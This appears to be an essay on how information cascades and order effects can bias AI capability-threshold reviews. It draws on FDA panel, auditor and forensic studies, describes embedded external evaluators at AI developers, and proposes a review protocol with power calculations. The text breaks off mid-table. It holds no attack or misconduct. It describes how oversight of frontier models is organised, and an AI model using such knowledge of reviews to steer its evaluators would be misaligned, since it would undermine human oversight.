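Developers involve several people in a determination partly so that one person's mistake doesn't decide it. This protection weakens when later judges follow earlier ones, because a document can then have far more signatures than independent opinions behind it.

### How a sensible judge comes to ignore the evidence

In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that following others can be rational for each person and still bad for the group. In an information cascade, each person repeats the earlier answers regardless of their own evidence.

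Suppose nine judges must decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Both answers are equally likely at the start, and each judge's private reading of the dossier is right 70% of the time, so a reading either way has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The judges announce their answers in turn without giving reasons. A judge who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own reading.

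The first judge says "crossed". If the second judge's reading points the other way, the odds are 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, a tie. The second judge then follows their own reading and says "not crossed", so the second answer always reveals the second judge's reading.

If the second judge also says "crossed", a third judge whose own reading points against a crossing should put the odds of one at 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or a 70% chance. The third judge therefore does best by saying "crossed" despite that reading. A third judge whose reading points to a crossing would say the same, so the fourth judge learns nothing from the third answer. The fourth judge and all later ones therefore face the same choice and also say "crossed".

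If the first two judges disagree, their answers cancel out and the third judge is in the same position as the first. The vote therefore proceeds in pairs. Both judges in a pair are right 49% of the time, both are wrong 9%, and they disagree 42%.

| Judges | Chance of no cascade before them | Vote settles on the right answer | Vote settles on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 49.0% | 9.0% |
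| 3 and 4 | 42.0% | 20.6% | 3.8% |
| 5 and 6 | 17.6% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| 7 and 8 | 7.4% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| 9 alone | 3.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Total | | 84.0% | 16.0% |

If the nine judges vote secretly instead, the majority is wrong only when at least five judges are wrong. The chance of exactly five wrong readings is 126 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7⁴, or 7.4%. Six wrong readings add 2.1%, seven add 0.4%, and eight or nine add almost nothing, for a total of 9.9%.

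Nine judges voting in turn are thus about as reliable as five voting secretly, who are wrong 16.3% of the time. Adding more judges hardly helps when they vote in turn. A panel of 21 is still wrong 15.5% of the time, compared with less than 3% if it votes secretly.

Open voting also makes agreement much less informative. The nine judges are unanimous 58% of the time when they vote openly in turn, and 4% of the time when they vote secretly. A unanimous secret vote is almost certainly right, while a unanimous open vote is right 84% of the time, the same as when two judges agree, because only the first two answers carried any information.

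Real people follow earlier answers less readily than this. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the game with coloured balls and urns in 1997, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early answers made them possible. But when Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments in 2010, he found that participants gave their own information too much weight, which lost them money but helped everyone who came later. Members of a real panel can also explain their answers, which gives the next person some evidence to weigh as well as a verdict.

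### What happened when drug panels stopped voting in turn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult drug and device applications. Until 2007, members voted aloud one after another and explained their votes as they went. Since 1 August 2007, they have voted at the same time by pressing electronic buttons and given their reasons only after the tally. The FDA made this change to stop later voters from following earlier ones.

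*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 committee meetings from 1999 to 2016, with 1,091 voting questions. About 45% of questions ended in a unanimous vote before the change and 26% after it.

If members had been herding, we would expect unanimity to fall, but the fall doesn't show how many had been voting against their own view. Newham and Midjord used the change in voting system to estimate this in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019). Their model assumes that each member forms a private impression of the drug and votes yes if it clears a bar, which is higher for more cautious members. "Expressive" members use only their own impression, while "herd" members also take account of the votes so far. Nobody can see which type a member is, so Newham and Midjord inferred the share of each from voting patterns under the two systems. An earlier version, *Herd Behavior in FDA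 Committees* (2018), used more than ten thousand votes.

They estimated that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. On average, 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, far fewer than half, because a willing follower has nothing to change when the earlier votes are split or already match their own view. In the nine-judge example, 23% of votes go against the voter's own reading, so the committees seem to have herded much less than is possible in theory.

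*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a different explanation for most of the fall in unanimity. Someone who expects to hear other people's votes will learn their opinions anyway, and so has less reason to draw them out beforehand. The researchers measured the breadth of each discussion using software that places words with similar meanings close together. After the change, discussions became broader, and members put more of their questions to one another and shared speaking time more equally. When the analysis accounted for the breadth of discussion, the effect of the voting rule shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

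This result is plausible but hard to confirm. A difficult drug may provoke both a wide discussion and a split vote, which would link the two even if neither caused the other. All the committees also changed their rules at once, so there is no comparison group that kept the old ones. If discussion did change, narrower conversations may explain some of what Newham and Midjord count as herding.

The study also found better decisions. A smaller share of the drugs that committees recommended were later withdrawn or given a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, even though committees recommended slightly more drugs. But Congress gave the FDA new powers over drug safety in September 2007, which could have affected later warnings. The measure also doesn't count good drugs that committees wrongly turned down.

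Simultaneous voting may not remove the effects of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined an FDA panel on circulatory devices. Members whose seats gave them a later turn to speak were more likely to vote in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. Herding alone would predict the opposite, since the last voters have the most votes to follow. Perhaps the majority forms around the views of early speakers, and those who disagree speak too late to change it. The study left out unanimous votes, where herding would have been most complete, so it is stronger evidence about speaking order than against herding.

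### Auditors in groups and in chains

Discussion can also remove an order effect found in members' individual judgments. In *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments*, experienced auditors from large American firms judged whether a company would survive. The order of the evidence affected individual auditors, but recency was no longer an important effect when groups made the judgment. Groups also gave less extreme answers than individuals and were more confident.

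Averaging the individual answers would have kept the shared bias, but in a discussion someone can point out that a loan on page 2 matters as much as a loss on page 9. The extra confidence is harder to evaluate, because it is justified if the members contributed separate observations but could also come from a cascade, in which members follow those who spoke earlier.

In most sign-offs, a senior person reviews a junior person's conclusion. Messier and Tubbs found that experience reduced recency in individual judgments. They also asked auditors to review a subordinate's judgment that already contained a recency effect. They expected the reviewer's experience to influence how much of the effect remained, but found only weak support for this. A developer therefore can't assume that a senior reviewer will correct a junior colleague's order effect.

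A chain of sign-off corrects an error only if later reviewers don't make the same one. Suppose a specialist's estimate is 20 points too low, and each reviewer moves the estimate they receive halfway toward their own. If the reviewers' own estimates are accurate, the error falls to 10 points after one review and 5 after two. If each reviewer reads the same file in the same order and is also 20 points too low, the error stays at 20 however many people sign.

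Signatures can also look like more evidence than they are. If four people who are each right 70% of the time independently conclude that a model is below the threshold, the chance that they are right is about 97%. If the last three followed the first, the chance is still 70%.

### Who knows what before the determination

At Anthropic, the specialists who write up the findings are like the first voter. They have seen the raw evidence and usually know their field best, so it makes sense for later readers to give their views weight. But the write-up may also anchor those readers' judgments.

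When colleagues then comment in a shared document, a person with doubts may take three approving remarks for three separate checks, when two of the commenters had read only one section or had been reassured by the first commenter. Silence is even harder to interpret, because someone who leaves no comment may agree, may not have read the draft, or may assume that a colleague has checked it.

The Responsible Scaling Officer decides alone, so can't be swayed by other voters but can be swayed by advisers. If nine advisers each gave a separate reading of the evidence, the officer could count them and get the accuracy of a secret vote. If they instead send one agreed recommendation, the officer can't tell from the final text whether all nine reached it separately or seven followed the other two. METR's account of its own staff is therefore useful because it reports which way most researchers leaned,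 which shows readers that opinion was split.

Outside reviewers have usually made their judgments after all these people. In its spring 2026 review of the evidence on automated research, METR drew on material from a previous review, including a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR therefore knew an internal reviewer's opinion before it finished forming its own.

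Reviewers can discuss a draft with the developer without changing their verdict. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions. Anthropic's influence would have come mainly at the start, because it had selected and organised everything the reviewers read.

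### Closer access for outsiders

Until recently, outside testers often worked on a model's final version shortly before release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. By then the developer's staff had used the model for weeks and probably had a view of its capabilities. But OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, with testers using their own methods.

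In autumn 2026, both companies announced that outside evaluators would work on their premises. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training and follow the decisions about it. Anthropic also said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what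 METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

METR had already done much of this kind of work for its assessment of Anthropic's pace in October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, and that Anthropic did not pay for it.

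The timing of that work makes it hard to say whose judgment came first. METR began on 12 August. Anthropic published its risk report two days later, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so METR knew Anthropic's conclusion when it judged the July models. For October, METR published its estimate five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met, but METR had already interviewed Anthropic's researchers, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's post, and Anthropic's prospectus had already warned that the threshold was close. Either organisation could have influenced the other, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent findings.

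OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. These first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they won't provide a second opinion on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

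The terms still show how such an opinion might be limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and receives the report before release. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce can run some tests of its own, but a review that begins with a company's tests may overlook questions those tests don't cover.

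Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people spent four months inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition that Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from unverified claims, but it could also filter out an employee's private doubts, the kind of information that a cascade hides.

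Embedded access lets outsiders judge a model before the developer does, but it also exposes them to the developer's opinions for longer. People who work beside Anthropic's risk staff for months will hear what those staff think well before anyone writes a determination. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. American regulators move these examiners to other banks every few years, partly to keep them from adopting the bank's point of view.

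### What discussion is worth

Keeping judges apart also has a drawback, because discussion can make them more accurate. Suppose it raises each of the nine judges from 70% to 75% accuracy before they vote in turn. The group then errs about 10% of the time, the same as if they had voted secretly without talking. The five-point improvement offsets the effect of the cascade, and correcting one misunderstanding about a test could easily produce a gain of that size. If the judges voted secretly after the discussion, they would err about 5% of the time, although the real figure would be higher because people who have talked together tend to share mistakes.

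Discussion doesn't always bring that improvement. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of students information about candidates for student president, dividing the best candidate's merits among the members. Most groups chose someone else, because they talked mainly about what everyone already knew. A capability panel has the same problem if a biologist, a security specialist and an engineer each hold evidence the others haven't seen. They need to share it before they decide, and hearing a colleague's verdict first gives them less reason to ask what the others know.

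People can share facts without sharing their verdicts, and structured group methods are meant to ensure that they do. To find the mistake in the Opus 4.6 survey, METR needed to know how staff had replied, but not what Anthropic had concluded from the replies.

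## Designs that reduce order and framing effects

Warning reviewers about order effects would be the easiest remedy, but it probably isn't enough. Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that people can't remove their biases by willpower, and that trying to suppress a bias can even strengthen it. But in Bambani's *The Role of Priming in Alleviating Bias within Auditor Judgement*, 40 volunteers judged two going-concern cases, and before the second case half of them received a prompt meant to make them more self-aware. Order effects disappeared in that half, but it contained only 20 people, split between two reading orders, so the result is weak evidence. Most other remedies change what people see, when they see it or what they have to write down.

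### Fixing the rule before the results

A reviewer who decides what "substantially" means after seeing the results can choose the meaning that supports the answer they already favour. In a 2005 study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, people judging applicants for police chief similarly tended to redefine the job's requirements to match whatever credentials a male applicant had. The bias disappeared when participants committed to the criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

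Medical trials show a similar pattern on a larger scale. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Medicine changed in other ways over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

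For the automated-research threshold, a developer could write down the baseline period, the method for choosing a breakpoint in the trend, and the share of a speed-up that counts as substantial. The choice of breakpoint alone could decide a close case, as the Mythos Preview trend showed. The developer should also write down how probable a crossing must be for it to add safeguards.

Setting the rule in advance means some argument over details before anyone knows which ones will matter. The main risk is that the company bases the rule on a test that later saturates. The company should be able to amend the rule, but it should date each amendment and publish the results under both the old and new versions, so that outsiders can see whether a late amendment changed the answer.

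### Evidence first, verdict later

A fixed rule doesn't stop an early verdict from influencing how people interpret the evidence. Sequential unmasking, the forensic method mentioned earlier, addresses this by having examiners record what a crime-scene mark shows before they see the suspect's fingerprint, so that they don't search the mark for features that match that print.

Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a stricter version called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners also record how confident they are in the first analysis, and laboratories limit later changes to that analysis. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It could also let them revise tentative judgments freely but have a second examiner, who doesn't know the first examiner's answer, review any change to a confident judgment.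 Some limit seems wise, because an FBI study found that in one mistaken identification, the examiner had made substantial revisions after seeing the comparison print.

In 2021, Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to other kinds of expert judgment. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the validity of testimony* that the method starts with the evidence that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. They asked 52 legal psychologists in what order they would examine a child's recorded interview, its transcript and the suspect's statement. The method's logic favours starting with the recording, but only 16 chose the order that Otgaar and colleagues recommend, while 19 chose the transcript, then the recording, then the suspect's statement. Some of the psychologists feared that the child's visible emotion would bias them.

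Capability reviewers would face the same difficulty. Automated scores are the most objective part of a dossier, but a saturated test is no longer very relevant, even though its near-perfect scores make a strong first impression. Transcripts of the model at work are more relevant but less objective, because someone has to choose which ones to include.

The evidence for the problem is better than the evidence for this solution. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners in one experiment changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after receiving information about the case. In the simulated facial-recognition searches, people thought a face looked more like the culprit's when they were told the software had scored it as a closer match, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. The closest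 test of the solution is Wilks's experiment, in which a partner's view had less influence on auditors who heard it after the evidence, but Wilks did not test recorded stages or limits on changes.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes William Thompson's reply to the common objection that context makes experts more accurate. He used a mathematical model to show that irrelevant context can sharply increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it lowers an examiner's standard for declaring a match. But much of the context in a capability review is relevant. The developer may know that a test was faulty or that a survey participant misread the question. Reviewers need that information eventually, so the method should delay the developer's explanations without removing them.

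Someone also has to separate the raw results from the developer's interpretation, which takes time and gives that person influence over what reviewers notice. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for this task in forensic laboratories. This separation would help less when the reviewers are staff who already know the verdict from working on the model.

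### Scoring the parts separately

Reviewers can still form their own verdict after a few pages, even when the original one is hidden. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Dan Lovallo proposed the mediating assessments protocol in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* to delay that judgment. A decision-maker lists a few key questions in advance, has people use the evidence to answer each one separately, and postpones the overall verdict until all the answers are in.

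In one example, a company is considering an acquisition. The team investigating the target ends each chapter of its report with a rating of how strongly that chapter's evidence argues for or against the deal, regardless of how important the topic is. Board members review the chapters one at a time and don't discuss the deal as a whole until they can see all the ratings. For the automated-research threshold, the separate questions might be how much of the researchers' work the model can do, how fast capabilities are improving, how much of the acceleration comes from AI, and whether it is likely to continue.

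The idea of scoring separately comes from job interviews. In 1956, Kahneman replaced the Israeli army's general impressions of recruits with scores on six traits. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than interviewers' intuition had, and adding an intuitive rating afterward improved the prediction further. In Paul Sackett and colleagues' 2022 review of hiring research, the correlation with job performance was about 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews also ask every candidate the same questions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to separate scoring.

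Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the protocol itself. A venture capital firm that adopted it said it saved time and led to some better investments, but Lovallo and colleagues warned that measuring its effects would take years. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a later account, describes the protocol's main purpose as reducing noise, which is random disagreement between judges. Reducing noise could make a panel much more consistent while its members still shared a bias.

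The method could also hide a decisive fact among several moderate scores. If one participant in an uplift trial produced a workable plan for a weapon, a low score on another question shouldn't cancel it out. The protocol allows for this by putting make-or-break questions first and ending the discussion if any answer is a deal-breaker. Its designers advise against fixed weights because they want executives to use intuition once they have seen all the scores. A developer that wants outsiders to check its decisions has more reason to commit to a formula, at least for deciding when to add safeguards.

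### Different orders for different readers

Adding readers to a panel doesn't remove an order effect that they all share, so the developer can give half of them the evidence in reverse order and average the estimates from both halves. In the worked example of the belief-adjustment model, the two orders gave final beliefs of 0.435 and 0.565, which average 0.5.

When auditors in a study by Koch and colleagues read eight items and answered at the end, their estimates of a company's survival rose by 0.8 points if the good news came last and fell by 10.9 points if the bad news did. A panel split evenly between the two orders would show an average fall of about 5 points. That average isn't necessarily right, but it doesn't depend on which order someone happened to choose.

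Averaging works less well when only one of the orders causes an error. Suppose two of six reviewers react like Sarnoff's order-dependent minority, who gave estimates about 38 points lower when the surprising card came last but did not err in the opposite direction when it came earlier. If all six read the surprising card last, the panel's average is 2 × 38/6, or 12.7 points, too low. If three randomly chosen reviewers read it last, the expected error is half as large, but there is a one-in-five chance that the three include both order-dependent reviewers and the full error remains. The median would protect the panel better because two extreme estimates out of six barely move it.

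The panel should combine probabilities rather than yes-or-no votes. If three readers say 45% and three say 55%, a vote would be tied even though the readers hardly disagree. The only extra requirement is that the sections of the dossier make sense in either order. I know of no experiment with expert panels that tests whether the combined answer is more accurate.

### Reference cases that stay the same

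Fixed examples can guard against both drifting standards and missed gradual change, because they let reviewers compare a new model with something other than the previous one. The venture capital firm keeps a "slate" of founders it has met and asks whether a new founder ranks among the best five or six on a particular skill or in the second quartile.

A percentile is more useful to an investor, who wants the best companies available, than to a capability reviewer. A model's percentile falls as stronger models join the list, even though the model is just as capable and dangerous as before. A capability slate should therefore stay fixed. It could include work samples from earlier models and from human researchers at known job grades, with a written explanation of what each sample shows.

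Examples alone may not be enough, since the markers who had model essays to refer to were still influenced by the essays they had just read. Practice with feedback has a better record. In frame-of-reference training, raters score examples, compare their scores with those of experts and discuss the differences. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sylvia Roch and colleagues found that this training improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation. It should work for grading transcripts or uplift reports, where experts can agree on scores. But if no model has yet crossed a threshold, the training can't include a known example of one that has, so the reference cases would be least certain at the most important point on the scale.

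### Making reviewers justify their judgments

Some order effects arise because people don't put enough effort into a difficult file. Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, tested whether having to justify a judgment to others would help. This requirement eliminated the recency effect among business students. The auditors showed no recency effect even without it, perhaps because their profession had already accustomed them to justifying their work.

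Accountability did not reduce the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when predicting what others know. Kennedy had expected this. In her account, recency results from a trade-off between effort and accuracy, so people show less of it when accuracy matters more to them. The curse of knowledge comes from information people already have, and trying harder doesn't remove that information. By the same reasoning, accountability might get a reviewer to reread the first half of a dossier, but it couldn't recover the difference between 1% and 45% from a survey that recorded both as "unlikely".

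Documenting one's reasoning also seems to help. *Mitigation of Recency Bias in Audit Judgment* (Cushing and Ahlawat, 1996) found that requiring auditors to do this reduced recency. *Eliminating recency with self‐review* (Ashton and Kennedy, 2002) found that junior auditors showed recency in going-concern judgments, and that a simple review of their own work eliminated it. Auditors who reviewed their work were also less likely to choose a report that contradicted their own estimate. Of all these designs, self-review perhaps has the strongest evidence for the effort it takes.

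Making reviewers justify their judgments can backfire if they know what their audience wants to hear. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it, don't know the audience's views, and expect questions about how they reached their answer. Few of those conditions hold when a specialist has to justify a finding to an executive with a release date in mind.

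Arguing for the opposite view is a stronger version of the same idea. In an experiment in *An examination of methods of improving audit judgment* (Chung, 1997), auditors argued against their first judgment before giving a final one. Those who had been wrong became more accurate, but those who had been right became less so.

Whether this helps a panel therefore depends on how accurate its first judgments are. Suppose that after the exercise, 30% of the reviewers who were wrong change their answer, and so do 10% of those who were right. If 60 of 100 reviewers start out right, 12 switch to the right answer and 6 to the wrong one. If 80 start out right, 6 switch to the right answer and 8 to the wrong one. Panels should probably use the exercise only for close cases.

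### Better questions

After reviewing Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6, METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of what access participants had to the model and for how long, in addition to the more detailed probability scale described earlier. It also suggested tracking metrics that might reveal acceleration earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, so that less would depend on the survey.

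A neutral version of the main question could ask for the probability, from 0% to 100%, that three months of specified improvements would let the model replace an entry-level researcher. Participants could then list reasons for and against, with half starting with the reasons for and half with the reasons against. The order matters because Chung found a primacy effect when auditors wrote arguments for both sides. Writing both sides also did not noticeably weaken the effect of framing, so the question still needs neutral wording.

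Forecasting research supports the finer scale. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events into the broad categories that intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. The forecasters could evidently make finer distinctions than the categories allowed, although they get feedback that capability reviewers lack.

Everyone who answers a survey should get the same follow-up conversation, preferably with someone outside the team that will use the results. METR criticised selective follow-up but did not recommend this remedy. Publishing the answers from before and after the follow-up would show how much it changed them. These steps won't help if staff still feel that one answer is disloyal, so whoever collects the answers should keep names from managers.

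### Private estimates before and after discussion

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, combines the independence of simultaneous voting with an exchange of information. Experts give estimates privately in each round, and between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons without names attached.

In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments comparing Delphi with simpler methods. Delphi did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. It did better than a plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies and worse in two. They recommended panels of five to twenty people with varied knowledge, and feedback that includes everyone's reasons. Without the reasons, people may just move towards the average, and their agreement is then little evidence of who was right.

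Some evidence also supports face-to-face discussion as a way to reduce order effects. *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments* found that the recency effect disappeared when auditors worked in groups, and an experiment by Chung suggests why. Groups were no better than individuals at weighing facts about a troubled company, but they picked out more of the relevant facts, both good and bad. In another task, groups were more accurate and more confident than individuals, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

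Researchers have begun to use Delphi in AI safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues examined an argument that a model lacked the ability to help with cyberattacks. They used a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models to estimate confidence in the argument's basic claims. This makes the process cheap and easy to repeat, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so ten copies provide much less independent information than ten experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a project that used both human and simulated experts. Neither project tested whether Delphi makes a threshold determination more accurate.

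### Where the designs conflict

In sequential unmasking, evaluators give an opinion at every stage, which is the procedure that most reliably produces recency effects. People can also become committed to their early opinions. Otgaar and colleagues cite an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict and then tended to stick to it.

A reasonable compromise is to have reviewers rate the strength of each piece of evidence as they read it, but estimate the overall probability that the model has crossed the threshold only at a few points, such as just before and just after they see the developer's verdict. This shows how the verdict changed their estimates without making them revise those estimates after every item. It may not remove recency effects completely, because reviewers can still keep a running estimate in their heads.

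Unmasking also prescribes one best order for the evidence, while counterbalancing requires at least two. An assessment can use both if it varies the order of only the raw results and always presents the developer's verdict last. Reviewers can be accountable and still give private estimates if the coordinator knows who gave each estimate but the rest of the panel does not.

### A specimen protocol

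This example covers one model and the automated-research threshold. Three of the six reviewers are developer staff who did not run the tests, and the other three are from outside the developer. A coordinator prepares the files but gives no estimate, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

| When | Who sees what | What they record | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
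| Before the final tests | Officer and reviewers see the threshold, test plan and reference cases | Baseline, decision rule, cut-off date for evidence | Experiment on hiring; records of medical trials |
| Days 1–3 | Reviewers see dated results without any verdict, in two orders | Score, confidence and reason for each question; no overall estimate | Delayed verdict: experiment with auditors. Separate scores: indirect. Two orders: inference |
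| Day 4 | Reviewers reread the file and their own notes | First private probability of a crossing | Experiments with auditors |
| Day 5 | Reviewers see one another's unnamed estimates and reasons, then discuss them | Second private probability | Delphi and group experiments |
| Day 6 | Reviewers see the specialists' analysis and recommendation | Third probability, with a reason for each change | Forensic proposal |
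| Day 7 | Officer reads the raw file and records an estimate, then sees the panel's | Determination, and reasons for any departure from the rule | Inference |

The results are dated because auditors in *“Order Effects” Revisited* relied less on reading order when they could work out the order of events. The coordinator should also label each result with the model snapshot it came from. No experiment has tested the whole sequence of steps, and steps that work separately may interfere with one another.

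The full review takes six reviewers seven days of full-time work, or 42 person-days, which is less than a third of what METR spent on its assessment of Anthropic's pace in October. A developer about to release a model may still be unwilling to wait, but much of the reading can start on an earlier snapshot while the final tests are running. If only one day is available, the developer should keep the rule written in advance, a private estimate before anyone sees the verdict, and a self-review. The rule should also say what happens if the review is unfinished on the release date. Unless the default is to add the safeguards or delay the release, a deadline gives people a reason to leave awkward questions open.

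Evidence that arrives late is harder to handle because people can give too much weight to what they read last, but it may also be the most important evidence in the file. A cut-off date helps, but it can leave a review out of date. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz thought this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

When a result arrives late, the coordinator can ask each reviewer how likely it was if the model has crossed the threshold, and how likely if it hasn't, given everything already in the file. Reviewers should answer before the overall judgment is reopened. Suppose the panel's median probability is 8%, safeguards are required at 10%, and reviewers think the result is twice as likely if the model has crossed the threshold. The odds double from 8:92 to 16:92, or a probability of about 15%, so the safeguards apply. Reviewers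 should then reread their earlier notes and, if time allows, wait a day before confirming the new figure. If the late result is direct evidence of a dangerous ability, the developer should add the safeguards first and finish the review afterwards.

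## Measuring order effects in an actual review

A panel that reads its dossier in two orders to average out an order effect can also measure that effect. The calculation is simple, but a reliable estimate may require more than a hundred readers, and a capability panel may have only six.

### One dossier in two orders

In the simplest design, a coordinator randomly gives half the readers a version of the dossier that ends with the evidence for a crossing, and gives the other half a version that ends with the evidence against. The contents are otherwise identical. Each reader works alone and gives a probability that the model has crossed the threshold. The estimated order effect is the difference between the two groups' averages:

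D = average (evidence for a crossing last) − average (evidence against last)

A positive D indicates recency and a negative D indicates primacy. Its standard error, which measures how much D would vary by chance, is:

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the estimates in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of readers. Suppose 16 readers are split evenly and the standard deviation in each group is 20 percentage points. The standard error is then √(400/8 + 400/8), or 10 points. If D were 12 points, about the gap among the German auditors, the 95% confidence interval would run from −9 to 33. The panel couldn't tell whether its readers showed a large recency effect, a modest primacy effect or none.

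### How many readers it takes

The power of an experiment is its chance of giving a statistically significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of readers needed per order is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The effect size d is the order effect divided by the standard deviation. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, or 10 points in the example, takes 63 readers per order by this formula and 64 after a small correction, for a total of 128. A panel with 8 readers per order has 80% power only for effects of at least about one and a half standard deviations, or 30 points. It would detect a true effect of 10 points only about 15% of the time.

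A significant result from so few readers would probably exaggerate the effect. In the example, D has to be more than about 21 points to be significant, so a true effect of 10 points would be significant only if it were measured at more than twice its real size. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, warns against estimating effect sizes from small pilot studies for this reason. He notes that when studies with about 20 participants tested whether older adults know more words than younger ones, their results ranged from 1.5 standard deviations in favour of the young to 2.5 in favour of the old.

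### What a null result would mean

If a developer tests 16 readers and finds no significant difference, it can't conclude that its reviews don't depend on order, because a real effect can also produce this result when there is too little data. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this inference one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

They recommend an equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) had earlier explained to psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. The developer first states the smallest order effect that would matter, such as 10 points in either direction. It can conclude that any effect is smaller than this only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10. With 16 readers, the interval extends about 18 points either side of D, so the panel would fail the test even if D were zero. The panel would need about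 70 readers per order to have an 80% chance of passing when there is no order effect.

The closer the estimates are to the probability that triggers safeguards, the smaller the order effect that could change the decision. For example, a rule might require safeguards at a 10% probability of a crossing. If every reader in both groups gives at least 30%, order probably didn't decide the outcome, even though the panel can't say how large the effect was. If the estimates cluster around 12%, a shift of 3 percentage points could change the decision.

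### Getting more from few readers

Radiology also has a shortage of expert readers. A systematic review, *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, found a median of six readers per study, and 69% had fewer than ten. Such studies get more data from each reader by having them read many images. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays under four conditions, with at least a month between sessions.

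A capability reviewer could read four different dossiers, each shortened to half a day's work, because 90 would be too many and a reviewer might still remember a dossier a month after reading it. The layout below is based on a Latin square, in which every dossier appears once in each row and once in each column. "For" means the evidence for a crossing comes last, and "against" means the evidence against it comes last.

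| Reader | Read first | Read second | Read third | Read fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
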